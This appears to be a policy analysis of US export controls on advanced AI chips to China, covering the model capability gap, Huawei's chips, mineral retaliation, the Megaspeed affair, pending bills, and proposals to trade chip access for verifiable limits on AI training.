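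Government tests compare Chinese and American models more directly. The UK AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Heffernan (2026) reports in *United States vs China* that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released that month, did significantly worse than the latest American models on such tasks in a joint American and British assessment. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found DeepSeek's models furthest behind in cyber and software engineering. A model can be much worse than the leaders and still be only months behind them, because the leaders are improving quickly.

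The Institute for Progress puts China about 6.5 months behind the United States across a wider range of abilities. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, writes that Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones in evaluations over the past year. The gap may still be narrowing. The Washington Post's *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test* reports that it has shrunk from the six to ten months observed a year earlier.

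User ratings make the gap look smaller still. The Next Web (2026) reports Stanford's finding that only 2.7 per cent separated the best American and Chinese models in March 2026. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The leading American model scored 1,503 and the leading Chinese model 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7 per cent of the Chinese model's score. That percentage means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means that users would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. Many questions are too easy to separate the two models, so the gap could be larger on difficult work.

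### Why does a large compute gap produce such a short lag?

The Institute for Progress calculated that a 16-fold advantage in training compute should give the United States a lead of about 13 months, according to Heffernan. Sixteen is four doublings, so this estimate implies one doubling every three and a quarter months. That is much faster than companies add chips, because better methods also let them get more out of each chip. If a rival with a sixteenth of the leaders' training compute is only 6.5 months behind, or two doublings, it is doing as well as if it had a quarter of their compute.

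The institute attributes the difference to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. This lets a laboratory use an American model's answers and worked solutions without repeating all the trial and error that produced them. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese laboratories, gives a similar explanation and also blames loopholes in the controls. China's government rejects the accusation of malicious distillation.

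Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* argues that distillation can't fully explain Chinese progress, because it can improve a model only so far and Chinese laboratories have published real innovations that American researchers recognise. Many Chinese models, for example, use a "mixture of experts" design, which needs less computation than other designs of the same size because it uses only a few of the model's parts to process each piece of text. Better methods and distillation both shorten the lag, so the lag alone isn't enough to tell how much each contributes.

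An AI company can also spend less by following the leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how laboratories with less compute pick up ideas through gossip, job moves and public information. Once one company has shown that something works, others can copy it without testing all the alternatives that failed. Research is the main reason AI companies aren't yet profitable, so a follower that avoids much of this expense can compete with far fewer chips.

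Chinese companies may also have fewer customers to serve, which would let them use a larger share of their compute for training. Six leading Chinese AI firms earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. Suppose an American company has 1,000 units of compute and uses 200 to train its next model, while a Chinese company has 100 and uses 50. The American company has ten times as much compute but only four times as much for training. Revenue is a poor guide to use, though, because Chinese companies charge much less. Having fewer customers also can't explain the gap between 16 and 4, since the 16-to-1 figure already refers to training.

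A shortage of compute may limit how many customers a company can serve before it affects the benchmark scores of the company's models. Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* reports that Moonshot came close to its server limit and stopped accepting new subscriptions while it added capacity.

### What Chinese developers say limits them

DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. According to Bloomberg, Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that OpenAI could devote a large amount of compute to research on its next generation of models, whereas serving customers took most of Alibaba's. Alibaba had fewer users than OpenAI but evidently still didn't have enough chips for research.

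Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* reports the same impression from visits to several leading Chinese companies in 2026. It cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry.

Chinese AI companies have paid well above normal prices and gone abroad for computing power, which they would hardly have done if they already had enough. Some still have reason to exaggerate their chip shortages, either to excuse falling behind American companies or to get permission to import Nvidia chips.

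### Did DeepSeek prove that controls are futile?

In November 2024, Ritwik Gupta, Leah Walker and Andrew Reddie argued in *Whack-a-Chip* that gains in efficiency had eroded the advantage the controls were supposed to protect. They examined Hunyuan-Large, a model from the Chinese company Tencent. They argued that Tencent could power it with H20s, weaker chips that Washington still allowed Nvidia to sell to China, because more efficient methods made up for the hardware.

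DeepSeek seemed to prove them right a few weeks later. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, performed about as well as leading American models. The company reported training it on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips for about $5.6 million, a figure that covered the final training run but not the research before it. In February 2025 its R1 model, built on V3, briefly matched the best American model on Arena.

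DeepSeek and Tencent used their chips well, but the controls had not yet deprived them of good ones. Their cases are therefore better evidence about the design of the early controls than about what China could do without American chips. Nvidia designed chips such as the H800 and the H20 to stay within the rules, and the H800 remained legal until October 2023. CSIS estimates that by then Chinese companies had bought about 790,000 H800s and similar A800s.

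According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek later tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but returned to Nvidia after failing to complete a training run, even with Huawei's engineers there to help. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* also reports that using Huawei chips delayed DeepSeek's next model.

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026, about sixteen months after V3, and said it had optimised the model for Huawei's Ascend chips. Reuters reported that Huawei's chips were used for some of the training. Cunningham points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that "training" covers several stages and that Huawei's statement didn't say which of them used its chips. Pre-training, in which the model learns from trillions of pieces of text, takes much more computation than the fine-tuning that follows. If Huawei's chips were used only for fine-tuning,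 V4 would be weak evidence that they can replace Nvidia's.

DeepSeek reportedly plans to use the Ascend 950 as its main platform for training V5 in 2027. If it succeeds, this would be the best evidence so far that a Chinese company can build a leading model mainly on Chinese chips. Other large Chinese technology companies still depend heavily on Nvidia's software for training.

Gupta and his colleagues were right that Nvidia and its customers would work around fixed performance limits, and that efficient methods would keep Chinese models close to the frontier. But controls on hardware may still be useful. Efficiency alone doesn't cancel the American advantage, because American companies can use the same methods on many more chips. Chinese companies also still need American chips, and the Institute for Progress expects American designs to provide about 65 per cent of China's compute in 2027.

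### What would China have achieved without the controls?

China's shrinking share of the world's AI computing power doesn't show how much the controls have delayed the country's AI development. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of that computing power at the end of 2025, less than in earlier years. The controls probably contributed to the decline, but American companies were also spending much more than Chinese ones. Goldman Sachs projected that five large American companies would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, compared with $102 billion for four large Chinese companies.

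A crude calculation from these figures puts the American advantage in training compute at about 7.5 to 1, instead of 16 to 1, if Chinese companies could buy the same chips at the same prices and each country's training compute were proportional to its spending. The difference is slightly more than one doubling, so at the rate implied by the Institute for Progress, the controls add three or four months to China's lag before distillation makes up any of it. The true effect could be larger, because Chinese companies would probably have spent more if the best chips had been for sale. It could also be smaller, because the controls may not account for the whole difference between the two ratios.

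Beijing's own restrictions have complicated the comparison since January 2026. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but about the same processing power, so the two million that Chinese companies ordered for 2026 would have added over 40 per cent to the institute's total of 4.6 million. Nvidia and Washington would not have supplied them all, but Beijing's refusals still caused part of China's shortage in 2026, and American decisions caused another part. According to ChinaTalk, ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Southeast Asia, and the Bureau of Industry and Security returned the applications without acting on them.

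The controls have also had less time to work than their dates suggest. Chinese companies could buy H800s until October 2023, foreign high-bandwidth memory until December 2024 and H20s until April 2025, and they kept using all of these afterwards. The short lag in 2024 and 2025 is therefore weak evidence of what a tight embargo would do. The lag could grow as those chips age and the stockpiled memory runs out, unless Chinese factories, smugglers or foreign data centres make up the shortfall.

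### How the controls score on the four yardsticks

| Outcome | Result by November 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Abandonment | None | IDC and Inspur expect China's AI computing power to grow by 88 per cent in 2026 and about 50 per cent a year to 2030 |
| Limitation | No sign of it | Companies have sought extra computing power abroad, and Moonshot turned away customers while it added servers |
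| Delay | Years in chipmaking, probably months in models | Huawei's chips are about four years behind Nvidia's, while leading Chinese models are about half a year behind American ones |
| Added cost | Substantial | Per dollar, a B300 does about 3.4 times as many calculations as Huawei's best chip, if that chip costs $20,000 |

The score for delay is the least certain. China might have trailed by several months even without the controls, in which case they caused little of its present lag. Unrestricted Chinese companies might also have overtaken American ones, which would mean the controls have delayed China by more than that lag. The spending figures make this less likely, but Chinese engineers have done well enough with limited hardware that it can't be ruled out.

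The added cost of the controls is easier to establish, though its size depends on what a company uses the chips for. Huawei's Ascend 950DT, the version with high-bandwidth memory, may match Nvidia's B300 on memory speed per dollar. Memory speed matters more than calculation speed for some of the work of running a model, so a company that mainly runs models for customers could lose much less by switching to Huawei than one that trains the largest models.

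## Which side can keep up the contest longer?

Export controls can hold China back only while Washington keeps them in force. In 2025 and 2026 the two governments took turns restricting each other's supplies, and Washington withdrew or loosened several measures. But it never lifted the ban on Nvidia's best chips, and in November 2026 it moved to stop Chinese companies from renting them abroad. Beijing promised countermeasures, but a week later it extended a pause on its own mineral ban. Neither side has conceded what it cares about most, though Washington has changed course more often.

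### Chips for magnets

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, and small amounts of some of them make strong magnets for electric motors, missiles and wind turbines. In December 2024, China had already banned sales to American buyers of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chips and weapons need. Most observers saw that ban as retaliation for the Biden administration's latest chip controls, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

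Within days of the rare-earth rule, Washington told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China, and Nvidia lost $4.5 billion on inventory and orders. Meanwhile, Chinese officials were slow to license magnet exports. Chinese customs recorded exports of 1,238 tonnes of rare-earth magnets in May 2025, about three-quarters less than a year earlier, and Ford shut a car plant in Chicago for a week because it had run short of magnets. In late May Washington raised the pressure by halting sales of chip-design software to China.

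Both sides eased their restrictions after talks in London in June. In July Washington restored the software and promised Nvidia licences for the H20, and by August Chinese magnet exports had recovered to 6,146 tonnes. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said at the time that the H20 decision was part of the agreement on magnets. His remark is the best evidence that Beijing's licensing won a concession on AI chips, though Observer's *Jensen Huang's Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also helped win it.

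The next round began on 29 September 2025, when a new American rule extended the Entity List to any company in which listed organisations held a stake of at least 50 per cent. Until then, according to Swanson's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025), the restrictions covered only the organisations named on the list, so a listed firm could buy through a subsidiary. On 9 October China announced much wider controls of its own. They added five rare earths and would have required a Chinese licence even for some goods made abroad, if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. This requirement resembled the foreign direct product rules that Washington uses for chips.

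Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff, then settled the dispute with Xi in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. About six weeks after introducing its subsidiaries rule, Washington suspended it for a year. China suspended its October controls and paused its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to American civilian buyers. It kept the April licensing system and its ban on exports for American military use.

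### From H200 sales to rented chips

Trump loosened the chip controls again in December 2025, when he agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 in China. Under the licensing rule that followed in January 2026, officials could approve chips with a performance score below 21,000, more than four times the 2022 threshold. The H200 scores about 15,800. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip, the B200, scores about 36,000, so it still faced a presumption of denial. Exporters also faced a volume cap, testing and a 25 per cent tariff, and had to certify that sales to China would not delay American customers' orders.

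Officials used the new rule freely. From December 2025 through May 2026, they approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to House committee data reported in HeadTopics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO as Open-Weight AI and Chip Export Rules*. But approval did not guarantee delivery, and Beijing kept most of the H200s out.

Washington changed direction on 16 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on remote access. Anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world needs an American licence if the centre gives companies headquartered in China, or in about 20 other restricted countries, access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure adds up the scores of all the chips involved. Twelve million units equal about 750 H100s, according to The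 Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

A Chinese company that wanted to rent 100,000 H100s without triggering the rule would have to spread them over more than 130 data centres. It couldn't then use them together to train one model, because the rule counts linked data centres as one.

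The rule also applies to chips after delivery. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre needs permission if it starts serving Chinese companies above the limit with chips it already has. Data centres already doing so when the rule took effect on 19 November have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Suppliers must find out who a data centre's customers are, and if the data centre won't tell them, the rule presumes that the suppliers know of a restricted use.

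The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the bureau sees a higher risk of smuggling there. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file reports.

How much the rule will hurt China depends on licensing decisions that officials have yet to make. They will judge data-centre applications case by case, and Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that they haven't said which factors will count. Remote access supplies roughly a fifth of China's computing power, so the rule could do serious damage if officials refuse most applications, but it will mainly create paperwork if they approve most of them. Data centres need no licence for computing power that Chinese companies use only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for shoppers.

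On 17 November China's Commerce Ministry said it would take countermeasures if Washington insisted on "going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). An easy countermeasure was to let the pause in China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports end on 27 November, as scheduled. Instead, on 24 November, China extended the pause until 27 January 2027.

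### How do mineral restrictions hurt, and for how long?

China's power over minerals comes from its share of production. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) cites US Geological Survey estimates that in 2025 China produced 99 per cent of the world's low-purity gallium, about 80 per cent of its natural graphite and 36 per cent of its mined antimony. The International Energy Agency puts China's share of rare-earth refining at about 90 per cent.

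Buyers spend little on these materials but can't easily do without them. As an invented example, suppose a factory makes 1,000 cars a day, earns $3,000 on each and needs $50 of magnets per car. A supplier that withholds the magnets loses $50,000 a day in sales, while the factory loses $3 million a day once its stocks run out. The real sums are also lopsided. The Geological Survey estimated that the United States imported about $170 million of rare-earth compounds and metals in all of 2024, not counting finished magnets. Nvidia earned $7.9 billion from customers headquartered in China in the three months to late July 2026, according to Observer. In lost sales alone, Beijing can restrict minerals far more cheaply than Washington can restrict chips.

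This advantage should shrink as buyers find other suppliers, though the change can be slow. Rare earths are fairly common in the ground, but they are so alike chemically that a refinery may need hundreds of stages to separate them. China interrupted shipments to Japan during a dispute in 2010, and Japan responded by financing Lynas, an Australian mining company. Although Japan is rich and had a strong reason to hurry, it took a decade or so to cut China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90 per cent to about 60 per cent.

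The United States began later but has spent more. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to buy a $400 million stake in MP Materials, which runs the country's only large rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. Without a guarantee, investors would worry that China might cut its prices and bankrupt a new competitor. The company plans to open a large magnet factory in 2028. Magnets for use at high temperatures also need dysprosium or terbium, which few refineries outside China produce, so shortages of those two metals could last longer.

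Buyers also get around mineral bans, much as they do chip controls. After China banned antimony sales to American buyers, the US imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico in the five months from December 2024, about as much as in the previous three years combined. Neither country mines much antimony, so a good part of it was probably Chinese.

America's dependence on Chinese magnets will probably be easier to end than China's dependence on American chips. An American carmaker needs magnets that are good enough, and once it can buy them elsewhere, China's threat to withhold them loses its force. China's chip needs, however, keep rising. Huawei expects to match Nvidia's B200 in late 2028, about when the new American magnet factory should open, but by then Nvidia will be selling something better. If this is right, Beijing's mineral leverage is strongest now, and each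 time Beijing uses it, buyers have more reason to pay for alternatives, which may be why Beijing prefers threatening to withhold minerals to actually doing so.

### Why Washington finds the controls hard to keep up

Governments impose sanctions, but companies have to carry them out. *When Are Sanctions Effective?* (2015), by the political scientists Navin Bapat and Bo Ram Kwon, models the consequences. A firm that obeys loses business in the target country, and foreign competitors may permanently replace it. The firm therefore has a reason to evade the sanctions, and its government has a reason to enforce them weakly, because strict enforcement lets other countries' firms take the market. If the target expects weak enforcement, it has less reason to give way.

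Suppose a firm makes a profit of 100 a year in the target country and faces a one-year ban. If all its customers would come back afterwards, obeying costs it 100. With a one-in-five chance of getting caught, a fine of 500 would be just enough to make obeying worthwhile. If a competitor would instead keep half of the customers for another four years, obeying costs 300, and the fine has to be 1,500. The competitor triples the fine needed to enforce the sanctions, even though the firm's trade with the target is no larger.

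A company can also avoid this loss legally by lobbying for weaker rules, as Nvidia has done openly. In early December 2026 Huang again argued against strict controls before a House panel, while accepting that there must be "boundaries", according to Associated Press' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Tells House Panel* (2026). Nvidia fits the model in one respect, since its competitor Huawei could keep the customers Nvidia loses. But customers headquartered in China provide only about 8 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. When chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell many of them elsewhere, so it has more to fear from losing future customers than from losing this year's sales.

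Allied companies often depend more on China than Nvidia does. China accounted for about 36 per cent of ASML's sales in 2024, and ASML and its Japanese counterparts would lose a much larger share of their business if they had to stop selling there. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and its full title includes the phrase "multilateral alignment".

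Allies can also suffer retaliation for measures that Washington designed. The subsidiaries rule would have covered Nexperia, a chipmaker in the Netherlands whose Chinese owner was already on the Entity List. The Dutch government took emergency powers over Nexperia at the end of September 2025, and China responded by blocking exports of the simple chips that Nexperia packages in China. European carmakers warned that they might have to stop production. The Dutch government suspended its order in November, after China had begun to allow the exports again.

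The November 2026 rule treats partners unevenly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that the rule will disrupt chip designers in Israel, because they can't qualify for one of its main exemptions, whereas officials will presume in favour of approving most sales to the United Arab Emirates. In Southeast Asia, the rule puts local data-centre companies at a disadvantage to American ones. The bureau threatened import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion. That threat might secure their cooperation, but it will also give them a reason to want the rule relaxed.

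### What is known about Nvidia and Megaspeed

The Megaspeed affair exposed disagreements within the US government, although many of the accusations remain unproven. Megaspeed International is a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and rented out computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. Renting was legal at the time, but officials have been investigating since 2024 whether chips also went to China itself, which would have been illegal.

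Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) gives the official timeline. In May 2025, the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month. The department did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until 23 November 2026, almost a year and a half later.

That listing cites a "significant risk" that Megaspeed and six other companies would be involved in diverting chips, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. It isn't a finding of smuggling, and Megaspeed denies breaking American rules. Alibaba, which owns one of the seven, calls its subsidiary's listing a mistake and says it will challenge it. Prosecutors had announced no charges by 1 December, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control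 inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

The case became a scandal because of Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who isn't related to him. The New York Times reported in October 2026 that US officials had concluded she was passing information to Beijing. China's government denies this, and no court has ruled on it. He acknowledged the relationship, resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later, after Trump intervened with Nvidia's board.

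On 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," as Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing*. He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law, and CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today* reports that he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted chips. Nobody has established that Nvidia took part in the smuggling.

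The dispute between government departments is better documented. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had wanted to list Megaspeed for months, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid China Chip Scandal*. The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book". When its own bureau issued the remote access rule, it announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work and written the text, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). This suggests that Commerce did not fully support the rule.

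Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that even the Megaspeed listing was ineffective because it left out the foreign direct product rule, which is needed to cover chips made abroad, as most of Nvidia's are (HeadTopics, *US-Sanktionen*, 2026). The November rule closes some of that gap, since advanced chips now generally need a licence to enter Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand.

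### Who gave way?

| Measure | Introduced | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| US ban on the best AI chips for China | October 2022 | Washington kept it |
| Chinese ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for US buyers | December 2024 | China paused it for civilian buyers, now until 27 January 2027 |
| Chinese licensing of seven rare earths | April 2025 | China kept it through the October 2025 truce |
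| US licence requirement for the H20 | April 2025 | Washington agreed in July 2025 to grant licences |
| US rule on subsidiaries | September 2025 | Washington suspended it in November 2025 |
| Wider Chinese rare-earth controls | October 2025 | China paused them, now until 10 January 2027 |
| US rule on remote access | November 2026 | Washington put it into force despite Chinese threats |

This record can be read as showing that Beijing had the greater resolve and forced Washington to give way. Lutnick's remark about magnets supports that reading, as does Washington's suspension of the subsidiaries rule within weeks of China's response. Chinese pressure may also have prevented some measures. American news reports cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* said Trump had put off tougher chip limits before he met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026. Asked about divisions in his administration,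 Trump said he didn't think "you want to insult China just before you get there".

The H200 decision is weaker evidence for this reading. Beijing would presumably have wanted the chips if it had forced Washington to offer them, but it turned most of them away. Nvidia's lobbying explains the offer at least as well as pressure from Beijing does.

The other reading is that Washington defended what mattered and then tightened its controls. Over two years it made concessions only on weaker chips or on rules it had just introduced, and it kept Blackwell chips off limits. It issued the remote access rule two days before Trump landed in China. By early December Beijing had not followed through on its threat.

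This reading overstates Washington's steadiness. VOA reports that Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, thinks the Huang scandal drove the November rule. Officials who tighten a policy because of a scandal may loosen it once attention fades. Trump also told Fox News that Nvidia might be able to sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. That would restore the "sliding scale" that Sullivan rejected in 2022.

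The evidence suggests that Beijing can make Washington withdraw a new measure when Chinese retaliation threatens to stop factories, but not that it can make Washington sell its best chips. China is using its minerals mainly to deter further controls. The threat did not prevent the November rule, though it may have delayed something stricter.

Beijing also has its own reasons to avoid a fight. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg, in an article carried by NDTV, that "Trump is Xi's best option" and that China needs to stop the spiral of new controls. Cutting off minerals would weaken the American leader most willing to make deals with China. Beijing's restraint therefore doesn't show that it is losing the will to compete.

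Mack described how Americans turned against the Vietnam War as its toll rose. Domestic politics has worked differently with the chip controls, which do most voters no harm they would notice. The loudest complaint in Congress is that the administration enforces them too weakly, and the pressure to relax them comes from companies and from a president who wants trade deals.

### What Congress could make permanent

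A president can drop a regulation almost as easily as he can issue one. In January 2025 the Biden administration published its AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. That May, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and it formally repealed it in November 2026. A law would be much harder to undo. Miller found that American threats to punish countries for seeking nuclear weapons became more believable once Congress had written the penalties into law, and writing chip controls into law could have the same effect.

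Several bills would move in that direction. The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to have location verification and exporters to report any that had been diverted. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would give controls on rented computing power a firmer legal basis. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China, as it can with major arms exports.

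Support for such bills grew after Huang's return. Lawmakers from both parties called for new legislation, according to Khaleej Times' *US lawmakers criticise Nvidia decision to reinstate Jensen Huang as CEO* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will take charge of the committees in January. Kevin Cramer, a Republican senator, predicted that an export-control bill would get enough votes to override a veto, according to Freedom Bunker's *Jensen's Back, And Congress Is Coming For Him* (2026). But he said this at the height of the scandal, and Nvidia still has influence and the president's support.

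China would probably react more strongly to the MATCH Act than to any of these. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that limits on chipmaking equipment were likely to be "a pretty big red line". This fits Beijing's priorities, because China can refuse Nvidia's chips and still pursue self-sufficiency, but its chip factories need foreign machines and parts to expand.

The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. Washington has already announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, and VOA reports that Beijing reserved the right to respond. China's pause on its mineral ban ends on 27 January, three weeks before data centres that serve large Chinese customers need American licences. Beijing will be free to reimpose the ban just as it learns how strictly Washington intends to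 apply the November rule.

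## Could controls be traded for limits on AI?

Washington has eased some chip controls in return for magnets, but it has never offered to lift them if China limits its AI programme. Such an offer would use the controls to try to coerce China, rather than only to deny it chips. For the offer to work, both governments would have to be able to define the limit and check that China was keeping to it. Beijing would also have to believe that the controls would stay lifted after the president who made the offer left office.

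### What exactly would China limit?

The computation used to train a single model is the easiest thing to limit. Regulators can estimate it before training starts, whereas they often learn what a model can do only afterwards. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes 10²⁶ operations as the emerging standard for extra government scrutiny, about five times his figure for OpenAI's GPT-4.

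Under Belfield's plan, a company would have to notify its government before a training run above the threshold, and might later need permission. A treaty with China could go further and ban such runs. Belfield expects the reporting threshold to rise over time, so that it keeps covering only the largest models. A ban meant to hold capability steady would need a falling threshold, because better methods reach the same capability with less computation. If the computation needed for a given capability halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would need an eighth as many in three years.

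The limit would also have to cover Chinese chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger could perform 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks at 40 per cent of its theoretical speed, so a limit on American chips alone would leave China free to train very large models.

Military uses are harder to define. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation. Even a clear rule would be harder to verify than the number of chips in a building, because an inspector can't easily tell whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or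 simply accepted it.

### Chips in exchange for inspections

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, wants to make access to advanced chips the reward for accepting AI rules. Each country would regulate its largest training runs, and an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would certify countries whose rules met a common standard. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", countries without certification could not import the most advanced chips. He thinks suppliers could enforce this more easily than nuclear controls. Each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of dual-use goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many of the steps in making an AI chip can each be performed by only one to three companies.

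Inspectors would start with a registry that numbered every advanced chip, then check at random that the chips were where their owners said they were. They could also send a calculation to a randomly chosen chip and time the response. A late response would suggest the chip was busy with an undeclared training run, without revealing anything else about the work.

These checks work best on chips that inspectors know about. In 1994, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production under international inspection in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. *Getting the Balance Right* (Millar, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) says that North Korea kept its promise on plutonium but secretly pursued uranium enrichment. China could similarly open its Nvidia data centres to inspectors while training a forbidden model on unregistered Huawei chips. A large data centre is hard to hide because of its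 size and electricity use, but inspectors would still need to see inside to know what it was doing.

Chips could do some of the checking themselves, and the location checks in the Chip Security Act would be a first step. Researchers working on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" have proposed adding a secure processor to each AI chip, inside a tamper-proof casing, that would check whether the chip's work complied with agreed rules and could block work that didn't. Both governments could inspect the design.

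Beijing has shown how it might react to a design that only Washington controlled. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, and cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The complaint also suited Beijing's campaign to promote Chinese chips, so it may overstate the government's fears. But a foreign government that could locate or disable a chip would have power over whoever bought it, and any buyer in China's position would object.

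Belfield's plan would most influence countries that must import their chips, such as the Gulf states and Malaysia. China makes its own chips, so it would lose less by refusing. His fourth proposal, a joint AI project led by the United States and its allies, could also make the bargain less attractive to Beijing. Belfield places agreements with adversaries in the project's last stage, so China might have to accept limits while a rival coalition built the most advanced systems.

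### Libya gives up its programme

China would also have to decide whether to believe an American promise. Governments wary of such promises most often cite Libya. In December 2003, after months of secret talks with the United States and Britain, Muammar Gaddafi announced that Libya would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Libya handed over centrifuges and a bomb design bought from A. Q. Khan's network. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. Gaddafi also received security assurances, but these were informal, as Miller wrote for CNAS.

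In March 2011 the United States and its allies began bombing Gaddafi's forces, under a UN mandate to protect civilians during an uprising. Rebels killed him that October. Within days of the first air strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry said Washington had used promises of security to coax Libya into disarming, and had then attacked it. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, also contrasted Gaddafi's surrender of his nuclear equipment with Iran's refusal to give up its own.

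Both governments had an interest in drawing that lesson. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006, well before Gaddafi fell, so his fate can't explain why it first sought one. But the lesson doesn't depend on their sincerity, because Libya kept its side of the bargain and had no way to make the other side keep theirs when circumstances changed.

China's position is much stronger, since it has nuclear weapons and would keep them under any AI agreement. Giving up some AI development would not expose Xi to an air campaign like the one in Libya. He would have more to fear if American AI could eventually find China's missile launchers and submarines, because that would leave the weapons that protect China open to attack.

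### Iran limits its programme, and Washington leaves the deal

Iran's experience is closer to what an AI agreement would require, because Iran agreed to restrict its programme but kept part of it. In 2015 it reached a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran cut its stockpile of enriched uranium by 98 per cent and shut down two-thirds of its centrifuges, according to Millar and colleagues. It also agreed to admit inspectors and to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent for 15 years, far below the roughly 90 per cent that bombs usually need. In January 2016 the other parties lifted their main nuclear-related sanctions, which allowed Iran to sell more oil and recover frozen funds.

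President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly found Iran in compliance. Iran stayed within the limits for about a year, hoping that European governments could preserve the economic benefits. It began exceeding the limits in stages in mid-2019 and started enriching uranium to 60 per cent in April 2021. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025.

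This history partly supports both sides of the argument over a deal with China. Four years after Gaddafi's death, Iran accepted inspections and a ceiling on a programme it valued highly, so a broken assurance to one country doesn't rule out every later bargain. But Iran kept its expertise and many of its machines, which let it restart when Washington withdrew and made the deal less risky for Iran than Libya's had been for Gaddafi.

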